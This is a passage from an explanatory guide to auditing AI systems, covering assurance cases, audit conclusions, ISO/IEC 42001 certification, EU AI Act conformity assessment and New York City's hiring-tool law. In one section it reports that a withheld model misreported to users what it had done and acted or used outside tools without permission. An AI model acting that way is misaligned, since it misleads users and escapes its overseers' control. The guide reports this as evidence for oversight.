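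A detailed document can also contain mistakes. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. Six days later it expanded its account of what its alignment tests could not establish, and on 22 September it corrected results from a health benchmark it had misconfigured. It recorded both changes in a dated log. A customer who saved the first version would still have the wrong health results, so an auditor who relies on a system card should cite the version's date.

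### Assurance cases

An assurance case sets out a claim, the argument for it and the evidence behind each step. For example, the employer might want to claim that a year of parental leave will rarely stop its recruiters from reading an application they would otherwise have read. The claim depends on three steps:

| Step | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The tool keeps these applications in the top tenth | In the developer's test, 984 of 1,000 stayed there | The developer chose the wording of the test |
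| The employer runs the version that the developer tested | The file hashes match, and the live tool gives 500 test applications the same scores | None on the day of the check |
| Recruiters read the whole top tenth | A written instruction to recruiters | Nobody has checked whether they follow it |

The last gap is serious. If the top tenth contains 100 applications, adding a year of leave to one of them could move it from fifth place to 95th. The developer's test would still count this as a success, but recruiters who stopped after 25 applications would never see it. The employer can fill the gap by logging for a month which applications recruiters open. If the argument had not been written out, the figure of 984 might have seemed like enough.

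Aviation and nuclear power companies use similar arguments, known as safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to argue as rigorously as those industries do.

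People who write an assurance case usually want the system to be deployed, and may collect only the evidence that supports deployment. A reviewer should ask what would make each step in the argument false.

### What the report contains

The report starts with the scope and the criteria, including the date the parties agreed on them. The auditor then describes the methods: how large the samples were, who ran each test and what access the auditor had. Someone who took no part in the audit should be able to work out what the auditor did.

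The findings come next, graded by severity. The auditor has to define the grades, since "medium" could mean almost anything. For the screening tool, a critical finding could be one that makes any use unsafe, a major finding a missed criterion, and a minor finding a weakness that hasn't affected the results. Kim and colleagues use maturity grades in their report template instead. A major finding might look like this:

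| Part | Finding 1 |
|---|---|
| Title and grade | The tool misses the career-break limit (major) |
| Criterion | At least 980 of 1,000 applications stay in the top tenth after we add a year of parental leave |
| Evidence | 984 stayed when we used the developer's phrase, "parental leave"; 962 stayed when we used phrases the developer had not seen, such as "a year at home with my children" |
| Likely cause | The model handles the standard phrase better than others; we did not examine its internals to confirm this |
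| Effect | If 300 applicants a year would reach the top tenth without such a break, about 11 of them would drop out of it |
| Recommendation | Retrain the model, then retest it with new phrases |
| Developer's response | We accept the finding and will correct the fault in version 4.3 |

If the tool kept 98% of these applications in the top tenth, it would do this badly in fewer than one test in a thousand, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The auditor is less sure of the cause and marks it as "likely". The developer can dispute a finding in its response, but the auditor should leave the finding open until a retest confirms the repair.

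The auditor should connect each limitation to the result it weakens. For example, the report might state that "18% of applicants left the diversity form blank, and their answers could change the result for two ethnic groups." If it says only that "we relied on information from management," readers can't tell which results are affected.

### Four kinds of conclusion

Accountants have four standard conclusions, and ISAE 3000 sets out when to use each. The choice depends on whether the claim is wrong or evidence is missing, and on how much of the claim the problem affects.

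| Conclusion | When the auditor uses it | How it could read for the screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The claim holds in all material respects | "In our opinion, the developer's statement that version 4.2 met both limits is fairly stated, in all material respects." |
| Qualified | One part is materially wrong or lacks evidence, but the rest holds | "Except that the tool missed the career-break limit, the developer's statement is, in our opinion, fairly stated, in all material respects." |
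| Adverse | Errors undermine the claim as a whole | "The women's impact ratio was 60%, three ethnic groups fell below 80%, and the tool missed the career-break limit. In our opinion, the developer's statement is not fairly stated." |
| Disclaimer, a refusal to conclude | The missing evidence could affect the whole claim | "The developer did not let us run version 4.2 and could not supply its test records. We therefore express no conclusion." |

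With the result of 962, some auditors would give an adverse conclusion instead of a qualified one, because the career-break limit is one of only two limits. The employer should therefore read the auditor's reasons as well as the conclusion.

An unqualified conclusion also does not guarantee that the tool is good. If the developer changed its statement to admit that version 4.2 missed the career-break limit, the statement would be true and the auditor might issue an unqualified conclusion. ISAE 3000 would require the auditor to draw readers' attention to the failure, but a salesperson may mention only the unqualified conclusion.

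### Turning the report into a decision

The employer has four options:

| Decision | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Deploy | The tool meets every limit, and the people named in the risk register accept the residual risks |
| Deploy with conditions | The tool meets every limit, but some evidence is missing that the employer can safely collect during a small launch |
| Fix and retest | The tool misses a limit, and the developer has a credible repair |
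| Reject | The tool misses a limit and nobody knows how to fix it, it works no better than the current method, or the developer blocks an essential test |

Each condition needs a deadline, an owner and a consequence if it is missed. Without a consequence, the employer has in effect deployed the tool unconditionally. For example, the employer could launch a version that meets both limits in one department and switch it off after a month if recruiters have opened fewer than 95% of the top-tenth applications.

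The chief executive, or a director outside the hiring project, should make the decision to deploy. The developer separately decides whether to release the version to anyone. The auditor should make neither decision, because next year's audit would then cover the auditor's own decision.

Limits set in advance are most useful when a result is close to them. By the time the report arrives, the employer may have announced the tool and trained its recruiters, and someone will say that 962 is nearly the limit of 980. If the employer has written down that a missed limit means a retest, that person has to ask openly for an exception. The chief executive might sometimes be right to grant one, since 979 is hardly worse than 980 and the limit may have been a poor choice. But the record should name who asked for the exception and why, and the auditor's conclusion should not change.

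A limit can also trigger stronger safeguards instead of stopping a release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical cybersecurity threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks. OpenAI later concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the threshold and released the model in September with tighter security and more monitoring.

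OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A serious incident is a good reason to rewrite safety rules, and the new rules can be stricter. But if a company changes its rules while a model is close to a limit, it should publish which version it applied. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether the limit constrained the decision.

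### The withheld release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model could do more without human help than OpenAI's earlier ones, but internal tests showed it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

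OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company's own tests can stop a scheduled release. But OpenAI may have given up less than a company with only one product would have. It had launched GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna the same month, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, and expected its future models to be even more capable.

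OpenAI does not appear to have published a system card for GPT-6.1 Astra, the model's test scores or the limits it missed. It could presumably do so, since it released an addendum for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on deceptive interactions with users. It is also not publicly clear who made the decision, whether the limits existed before the tests, whether an outside evaluator checked the results, or whether OpenAI's staff still use GPT-6.1 Astra.

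These details affect how much anyone can learn from the case. If OpenAI applied a limit it had already written down, the same process should stop a similar model next year. If senior staff instead acted on unease about the results, a future team under more commercial pressure might decide differently.

### When a report goes out of date

GPT-6.1 Astra also shows why a good result for one version can't simply carry over to the next. The employer should decide in advance which changes require new tests, and how many:

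| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model or changes its default settings | All the tests |
| The developer changes the software that reads CVs | The 500 saved test applications first, then all the tests if any scores change |
| Recruiters start reading the top twentieth instead of the top tenth | The group comparisons and career-break test at the new cut-off |
| The employer uses the tool for warehouse jobs | The risk assessment, then all the tests on warehouse applications |
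| Different kinds of people start applying | The performance tests and group comparisons on recent applications |

A new product may need its own evidence even if the underlying model stays the same. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to GPT-6 Astra's system card covering "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on the model.

### Spotting a weak report

Suppose a vendor advertises that "independent auditors found an impact ratio of 0.91 for women". A buyer can't conclude much from this figure yet, even though it is well above 0.8.

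The vendor doesn't name the version that the auditors tested. It also doesn't give the sample size, which may be a bigger problem. If the tool recommended 100 of 1,000 men and 20 of 220 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would be 0.91, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.58 to 1.44. The women's true rate could be anywhere from little more than half the men's rate to well above the men's rate.

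It's harder to tell whether someone chose the criteria after seeing the results. Warning signs include a cut-off that no customer uses, such as the top 35%, and groups that the auditor merged without explanation. Bogen recommends that auditors disclose their assumptions, their methods and the version they examined. If the report gives no date for the criteria, the buyer can ask for the page of the audit contract that sets them out.

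Some vendors publish only a summary of the audit report, which can leave out a qualified conclusion or a failed test. They may have good reasons to withhold the rest, and even Illinois, which will require frontier developers to publish their audit reports, will let them make redactions. A buyer should still ask to read the full report under a confidentiality agreement, and treat the tool as unaudited if the vendor refuses.

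## Certification and conformity assessment

A vendor that won't share its audit report may offer a certificate instead, usually without the evidence behind it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only how the company manages AI. The EU AI Act requires developers to show that each high-risk product meets the law, and it allows many of them to assess their own products.

### From application to certificate

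If the screening tool's developer wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it applies to a certification body. That body must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifying any management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces most of both standards.

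**Application.** The developer proposes a scope, such as "design, training and support of applicant-ranking software at the Leeds office". It also says which work it outsources and whether a consultant helped build its management system. The certification body must check that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, so the developer shouldn't be able to certify its help desk and leave out model training. The developer also has to say which records, such as source code, it won't show the auditors. If the auditors need those records, the audit waits until both sides agree on access.

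In stage 1, the auditors read the documents, including the AI policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, and judge whether the developer is ready for a full audit. They list any problems in a report, and the developer can fix them before the next stage.

In **Stage 2**, the auditors check whether the developer follows its documented policies. They interview staff, watch them work and sample records, on site or partly remotely. If the policy requires a career-break test before every release, the auditors might pick five releases and ask for the results. Sampling can easily miss a problem. If the developer released 40 versions in a year and skipped the test for four of them, a random sample of five would miss all four 57% of the time. The auditors must tell the developer that sampling leaves this kind of uncertainty.

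A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. The auditors have to name the requirement and the evidence, but they may not suggest the cause or the solution. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system works. If the developer had never assessed the tool's impact on applicants, that would probably be major, while one missing signature would be minor. The certification body must verify that the company has corrected every major nonconformity before it grants the certificate. For a minor one, it only has to accept the company's plan to correct it. If it can't verify the major corrections within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2.

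**Decision and follow-up.** Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. If that happens on 15 June 2027, the timetable is:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| By 15 June 2028 | First surveillance audit |
| During 2029 | Second surveillance audit |
| Before the certificate expires in June 2030 | Recertification audit |

A surveillance audit always covers complaints, internal audits, earlier nonconformities, changes at the company and how the company advertises its certificate, but it needn't cover the whole management system. The certification body can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint. It suspends the certificate if the company refuses the visits or keeps failing to meet the requirements, and withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope if the company doesn't fix the problem in time. At recertification, the auditors examine the whole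 system again and review its performance over the three years.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate is evidence of how the company managed AI, within the stated scope, when the auditors visited. It does not show how accurate or fair a model is. A developer that releases a version every month will release 36 during the certificate's three-year life, and the auditors may have seen records for only a few of them. The audit also does not check whether the company obeys the law, according to a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1.

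Under ISO/IEC 42006, each certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A certified developer may not put the certification mark on its product or imply that the certification body approved the product. Advertising "our ISO 42001-certified hiring tool" would therefore break the rules, and a buyer who sees the claim can complain to the certification body, which has to deal with misleading references.

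AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates, according to CEPA, a policy research centre. CEPA warns that these don't guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude, but argues that they give nervous customers evidence of an outside examination. That seems right. A company with a certificate should at least have someone responsible for dealing with faults that customers report.

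### Who checks the certification body

ISO writes standards but doesn't inspect companies or issue certificates. Private certification bodies do that, and accreditation bodies such as UKAS check their work, sometimes by sitting in on an audit. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another under international agreements. In most countries, a certification body can still sell certificates without accreditation.

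ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, after some companies already had certificates. Its main demands on each auditor are:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- at least four years' full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI
- at least 24 hours of training in auditing these management systems
- ten days of audits, or three complete audits, of management systems in the past five years.

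The team as a whole must also know about machine learning, impact assessment, data quality and bias. One year of AI work is not much preparation for judging whether a developer's bias test was sound, although the team can bring in a technical expert as an adviser. For up to two years after the year of publication, team leaders can meet the experience rules with audits of information security management in place of audits under ISO/IEC 42001.

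A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not do their internal audits either, even under another name such as "assessment". It can teach public courses as long as it gives only generic information. If a consultancy with ties to the certification body has advised a client, waiting two years before certifying that client is a recognised way to reduce the conflict of interest.

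These rules keep auditors from marking their own work, but the company still chooses and pays its certification body.

People also overestimate what ISO/IEC 42006 covers. Esther Mallowah, head of tech policy at the accountants' institute ICAEW, says in its *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025) that ISO/IEC 42006 is "not a standard for any and all AI audit and ...".

### The first accreditations

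UKAS gave its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to BSI after a pilot programme. BSI (2025) announced this on 17 November 2025, along with accreditation from the Dutch body RvA. CEPA dates the UKAS accreditation to January 2026, when BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) reported it. BSI added accreditation from ANAB, a US body, in March (BSI, 2026). ISOQAR had also gained UKAS accreditation by then, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), and LRQA has announced its own UKAS accreditation.

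There is no reliable count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ISO's annual survey is the usual source for such figures, but the 2024 results in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) cover 16 standards and omit this one. They list 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. BSI says 26% of organisations in its own research are taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001, but an organisation can do that without seeking a certificate.

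### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, a developer must complete a conformity assessment before it sells a high-risk system. The system's use determines whether the developer or a notified body carries out the assessment. A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products under EU law.

| Use | Who assesses the system |
|---|---|
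| Hiring, education, credit scoring and most other uses listed in Annex III of the Act | The developer |
| Biometrics, such as remote identification or emotion recognition | The developer, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

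The screening tool's developer would therefore assess its own product. It has to check that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that its technical documentation shows the tool does too, and that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. Without needing an outside review, it then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, adds the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database.

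A notified body would go further, reviewing the quality management system and the documentation, getting access to the training and test data, and running its own tests if the developer's were unsatisfactory. Its certificate would last up to four years for an Annex III system, or five for AI in a regulated product.

The CE marking looks much the same whether or not a notified body took part in the assessment. If one did, its identification number follows the marking. On a hiring tool, an employer should read the marking as the developer's own claim of conformity.

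Authorities can investigate later, but the fine a small developer risks is limited. For a company with annual turnover of €5 million, the maximum fine for breaking these rules would be 3% of turnover, or €150,000. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of each system in certain high-risk cases. A developer comparing only these sums would expect to save money by ignoring the law if it put the chance of the maximum fine below 16% to 27%, depending on the compliance cost. An authority can also order the product off the market, which would probably hurt the developer more than the fine.

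Self-assessment looks too weak for hiring software, because the developer gains by interpreting its own results generously and rejected applicants rarely see any evidence. But requiring notified bodies to do the assessments now might only create a backlog. Authorities could improve the system more cheaply by repeating the tests on a random sample of self-assessed products.

### Dates and the supply of notified bodies

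In December 2026, the Act doesn't yet require anyone to complete these assessments. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for Annex III systems, including hiring tools |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies that already work under the product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
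| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

The rules are more lenient for older systems. If the developer lawfully sells the first copy of the screening tool in the EU on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design to private employers without a conformity assessment. If the first sale is on 3 December, it needs one. This gives developers a reason to launch early. A significant change to the design ends the exemption, so a developer that often rebuilds its model may soon lose it. However, the regulation sets no numerical test for what counts as significant.

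When it proposed the delay, the European Commission cited the slow designation of notified bodies and missing standards. There is no reliable public count of the bodies designated so far. To increase the supply, the new regulation lets notified bodies for products such as medical devices also assess compliance with the AI requirements, if authorities have already checked that they meet certain rules on independence and competence. They can also submit a single application for designation under both the product law and the AI law.

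Late standards could make the shortage worse. CEN and CENELEC published the quality management standard in July 2026, according to CEPA, but the Commission still has to recognise it. Developers also need standards for the other requirements. A biometrics company can assess itself only if it has fully applied recognised standards or common specifications. If neither is available by December 2027, every company with a new high-risk biometric system will need a notified body at about the same time.

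### Schemes that look at products

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also offers insurance for agents. Desai reports that AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, recently announced a joint offering that pairs AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination.

In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The accountant could confirm that only three engineers can open a database of applications, but wouldn't normally test whether an AI assistant can be tricked into revealing someone's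 address. Technical testing of the assistant can check for this.

The joint offering includes retesting every quarter. A fault that appears at a random time would go an average of six and a half weeks before the next quarterly test, compared with 26 weeks for an annual one. This helps if a product changes often, though a vendor that updates its agent weekly would still release about 13 versions between tests. Frequent tests help only if they are hard enough, so the employer should ask which attacks the testers tried, how many times they ran each one and how many succeeded.

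IEEE CertifAIEd is older and wider in scope. Assessors examine a particular product against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. This addresses the employer's worries about the screening tool more closely than a certificate for the developer's management system does. The employer would still need to find out whether anyone measured the women's impact ratio in the top tenth, and what it was.

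### Who profits

Nearly everyone who promotes these schemes earns more when companies seek certificates. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for the 31-page ISO/IEC 42006. BSI publishes the British editions of the standards and also sells certification against ISO/IEC 42001. Pairing AIUC-1 with SOC 2 should bring work to the accountants who carry out SOC 2 examinations. Desai, who calls the pairing "a promising step", also works in the assurance business. IEEE earns money from its scheme, and notified bodies charge for their assessments. Developers that assess themselves under the AI Act avoid an assessment fee, but consultants can still charge them for preparing the documents.

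AIUC's insurance business could make it stricter than a certifier that only collects a fee, because an insurer loses money when a certified agent causes damage. But this holds only if AIUC bears a good share of the losses itself rather than passing them all on to another insurer.

### Cost, duration and shelf life

| Route | Object | Cost | Duration | Shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management system | Depends on audit time, with fees every year | Typically months, and longer after a major nonconformity | Three years, with annual surveillance |
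| EU self-assessment | One high-risk system | No certifier's fee, but the developer pays for compliance | Depends on the state of the developer's records | Until the developer substantially modifies the system |
| EU notified body | One high-risk system and the developer's quality management | Compliance costs plus the notified body's fee | Also depends on the notified body's queue | Up to four or five years, unless the system changes substantially |
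| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | A company's controls and an AI agent | Fees for the examination and for repeated tests | A type 2 report needs months of evidence | The SOC 2 report covers a past period; testers return every quarter |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | One product | Depends on the product | Depends on the evidence available | Check the date on the certificate |

The quote for a first ISO/IEC 42001 audit may leave out the cost of later visits. Suppose the certification body charges €1,500 a day and needs eight days for the two stages and three for each of two surveillance audits. The first certificate costs €12,000, but the company will pay €21,000 over the cycle, excluding recertification and staff time. Certification bodies can't simply shorten the visit to cut the price, since ISO/IEC 42006 has rules for calculating audit time. CEPA notes that large companies can absorb the cost of following both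 ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standard, while small vendors may struggle.

For the assistant, quarterly attacks by outside testers would be worth paying extra for, provided that the employer can see the results.

### How to read a certificate

Suppose that in December 2026 the developer sends the employer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate is the developer's first and was issued on 10 June 2025.

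| Part of the certificate | What it contains | What the employer should notice |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Development of interview-scheduling software, Leeds" | The screening tool ranks applicants, so the certificate doesn't cover it |
| Accreditation mark | None | The certification body may not have accreditation for this standard |
| Dates | Issued 10 June 2025, expires 9 June 2028 | The first surveillance audit was due by June 2026, and the certificate is older than ISO/IEC 42006 |
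| Statement of applicability | Version 3 | The employer needs version 3 itself to see which controls the company excluded |

The scope alone rules this certificate out as evidence about the screening tool. If the scope had matched, the employer could then have checked which controls the developer had excluded. For example, a developer whose assistant runs on another company's model should explain why it left out the controls on suppliers.

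An audit may be sound even if the certificate has no accreditation mark. If there is a mark, the certification body may be accredited only for another standard, not for AI management systems. The employer can check the scope of the accreditation with the accreditation body, and can ask the certification body whether the certificate is still valid and what it covers. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certification body to answer such requests, though a client can sometimes have the details restricted, for instance for security reasons.

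## What audits have been shown to achieve

Audits and certificates cost money, so the employer may ask whether they improve AI systems. The answer depends on what counts as success.

| Possible success | What would show it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The audit finds faults | Problems that nobody had reported before | Plenty, for many kinds of system |
| Someone fixes the faults | A retest of the same product | A few cases, of which facial analysis is the best known |
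| Fewer people suffer harm | Results for affected people, with and without audits | Very little for AI; the experiment with factories in Gujarat comes closest |
| People trust the right systems | Buyers rely more on systems that later do well | Hardly any |

Researchers mostly count the faults that audits find, because this requires access only to the product. But finding a fault doesn't always lead to a fix. Kim and colleagues found real problems in a document-tagging tool that the firm had already stopped using. When a developer does fix a fault, the audit may not be the reason. Epic, for example, had begun work on its new sepsis model before the critical study of the old one appeared.

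### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 is the longest test of mandatory bias audits. Employers must post a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use an automated tool, but the law sets no pass mark. In theory, this publicity lets applicants avoid biased tools and gives employers a reason to choose tools that won't embarrass them, but only if people can find the audits.

*Null Compliance* (2024) tested whether they can. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. The researchers checked what the students found, then emailed the employers to ask whether they had missed anything. This turned up two more audits. The final counts were:

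| Employers | Checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents.

The 5% figure may be too high for employers in general. The researchers drew their sample from a pool of 511 employers. The pool included employers from a pilot study, which had already found 14 with published audits. If all 14 were in the pool, a random sample of 391 would include about 11 of them, more than half of the 18. The pool also consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the study provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

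### Why silence doesn't prove a breach

It's tempting to conclude that 95% of the employers broke the law, but an employer with nothing on its website may:

- use no automated hiring tool
- use one without knowing about the law
- have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit but be keeping it private
- send its notices to applicants by email or post
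- have put the documents where hardly anyone will find them.

Some of these are lawful and others aren't, and an outsider can't tell which applies. The researchers call this "null compliance".

The third possibility matters most. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same screening tool can therefore have different duties. An employer whose recruiters read only the top tenth of the ranking would probably be covered, because the ranking alone decides which applications they open. Another could say its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and outsiders could not easily check.

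Employers use this freedom. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, though it still used them elsewhere. This is a rare sign that the law changed what an employer did, but it isn't clear that applicants gained, because human recruiters can also be biased and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

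The documents that students did find were little help to applicants. None of the audit reports explained enough for a reader to decide whether to apply, and only three notices mentioned what kinds of data the tool used.

### Why the published audits looked so good

The audits contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. This could mean that the tools treat groups fairly evenly, or that organisations with worse results did not post their audits. *Null Compliance* cites a companion study by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in which interviewees from the audit industry said that many hiring tools on the market, if not most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients that paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it.

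Selective publication could reconcile the two accounts. Suppose 100 employers each have one tool audited, and 40 of the tools have a ratio below 0.8. If only two of those 40 employers publish their results but all of the other 60 do, 97% of the published audits will show a ratio of at least 0.8, although only 60% of the tools have one.

In one suggestive case, an employer took its audit down before the study began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may have removed the audit only because it had stopped using the tool, but it didn't answer the researchers.

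The impact ratios could also look good without anyone hiding anything. The median measure can miss a gap near the top of a ranking, and employers left out 20% of the ratios because the groups were too small. So the published figures can't show that the city's hiring tools are mostly fair.

Employers have a reason to keep a bad result private. The penalty for doing so is up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination case can cost more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer to risk the fine, especially if the city seldom imposes one.

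### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had mostly waited for complaints, and it received two in two years. State auditors called the city's helpline to test how it handled complaints, and three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. They work for a consultancy that sells audits of hiring tools and would benefit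 from stricter enforcement.

The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But two complaints are poor evidence of how common non-compliance is, because the helpline misdirects callers and most applicants can't tell that a tool has ranked them.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies posted the results. The figure counts possible violations, not companies found to have broken the law. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the review didn't cover any that used a tool without publishing one.

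The department's commissioner at the time had warned the city council in June 2025 that the department was "not a subject matter expert" in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The state's auditors found that the department had hardly used the city's technology office, which could have supplied some expertise.

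The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, check that employers renew their audits each year, and sometimes ask for a demonstration of a tool. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, to study why complaints were so rare, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. The state's auditors concluded that the department may investigate proactively, although *Null Compliance* had described the law as giving it no power to do so.

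### Enforcement in 2026

The department has since become more assertive. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

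This has had no visible effect on Local Law 144 yet. In August 2026, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still described the original duties and how to complain, with no new rules or penalties. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but does not change private employers' duties.

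More than three years after enforcement began, nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. To find out, researchers would need to know which employers use the tools and how applicants fare at each one before and after an audit, but the law doesn't require employers to report either.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known evidence that an audit can lead to repairs comes from outside researchers with no legal authority. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested three commercial products that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. *Gender Shades* used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and reported errors separately by sex and skin type. The products misclassified less than 1% of lighter-skinned men, but 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women.

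Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies the results and gave them a chance to respond before naming them. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini retested the products with the same pictures and added two companies. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Named in the first study? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
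| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The Gender Shades audit tested software from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii that classifies faces by gender, and published the results with the companies' names. All three companies' products improved a lot in little more than a year. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not covered, were selling products that did about as badly on darker-skinned women as those of the three named companies had in 2017.

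Public naming may have mattered more than the method. The test was simple, and any of the five companies could have run something like it on its own product. Amazon and Kairos, which the published study did not name, could also read it and see what to look for. But newspapers printed the named companies' error rates side by side, where customers could compare them.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, though. It includes only two companies, Amazon and Kairos, and nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may also have improved from an even worse starting point. The second test also used the same pictures, so a company could have tuned its product to do well on similar pictures without improving as much on others. I still think the study caused most of the change, because errors fell furthest for the group it had highlighted.

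Naming a company doesn't always get it to accept an audit's findings. Amazon publicly disputed the follow-up's method when the audit appeared in January 2019. Reducing errors also doesn't necessarily reduce harm, because a product that classifies gender more accurately can still be used on people who never agreed to it. In 2022 Microsoft decided to withdraw its gender classification feature instead of improving it further.

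New York City's law also relies on publicity, but each employer decides whether it is covered and posts its own result. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the companies themselves and put every product through the same test. The city has no central register of audits, and employers use different data, so a buyer can't easily compare hiring tools to see which vendor does worst.

### Which audits lead to accountability

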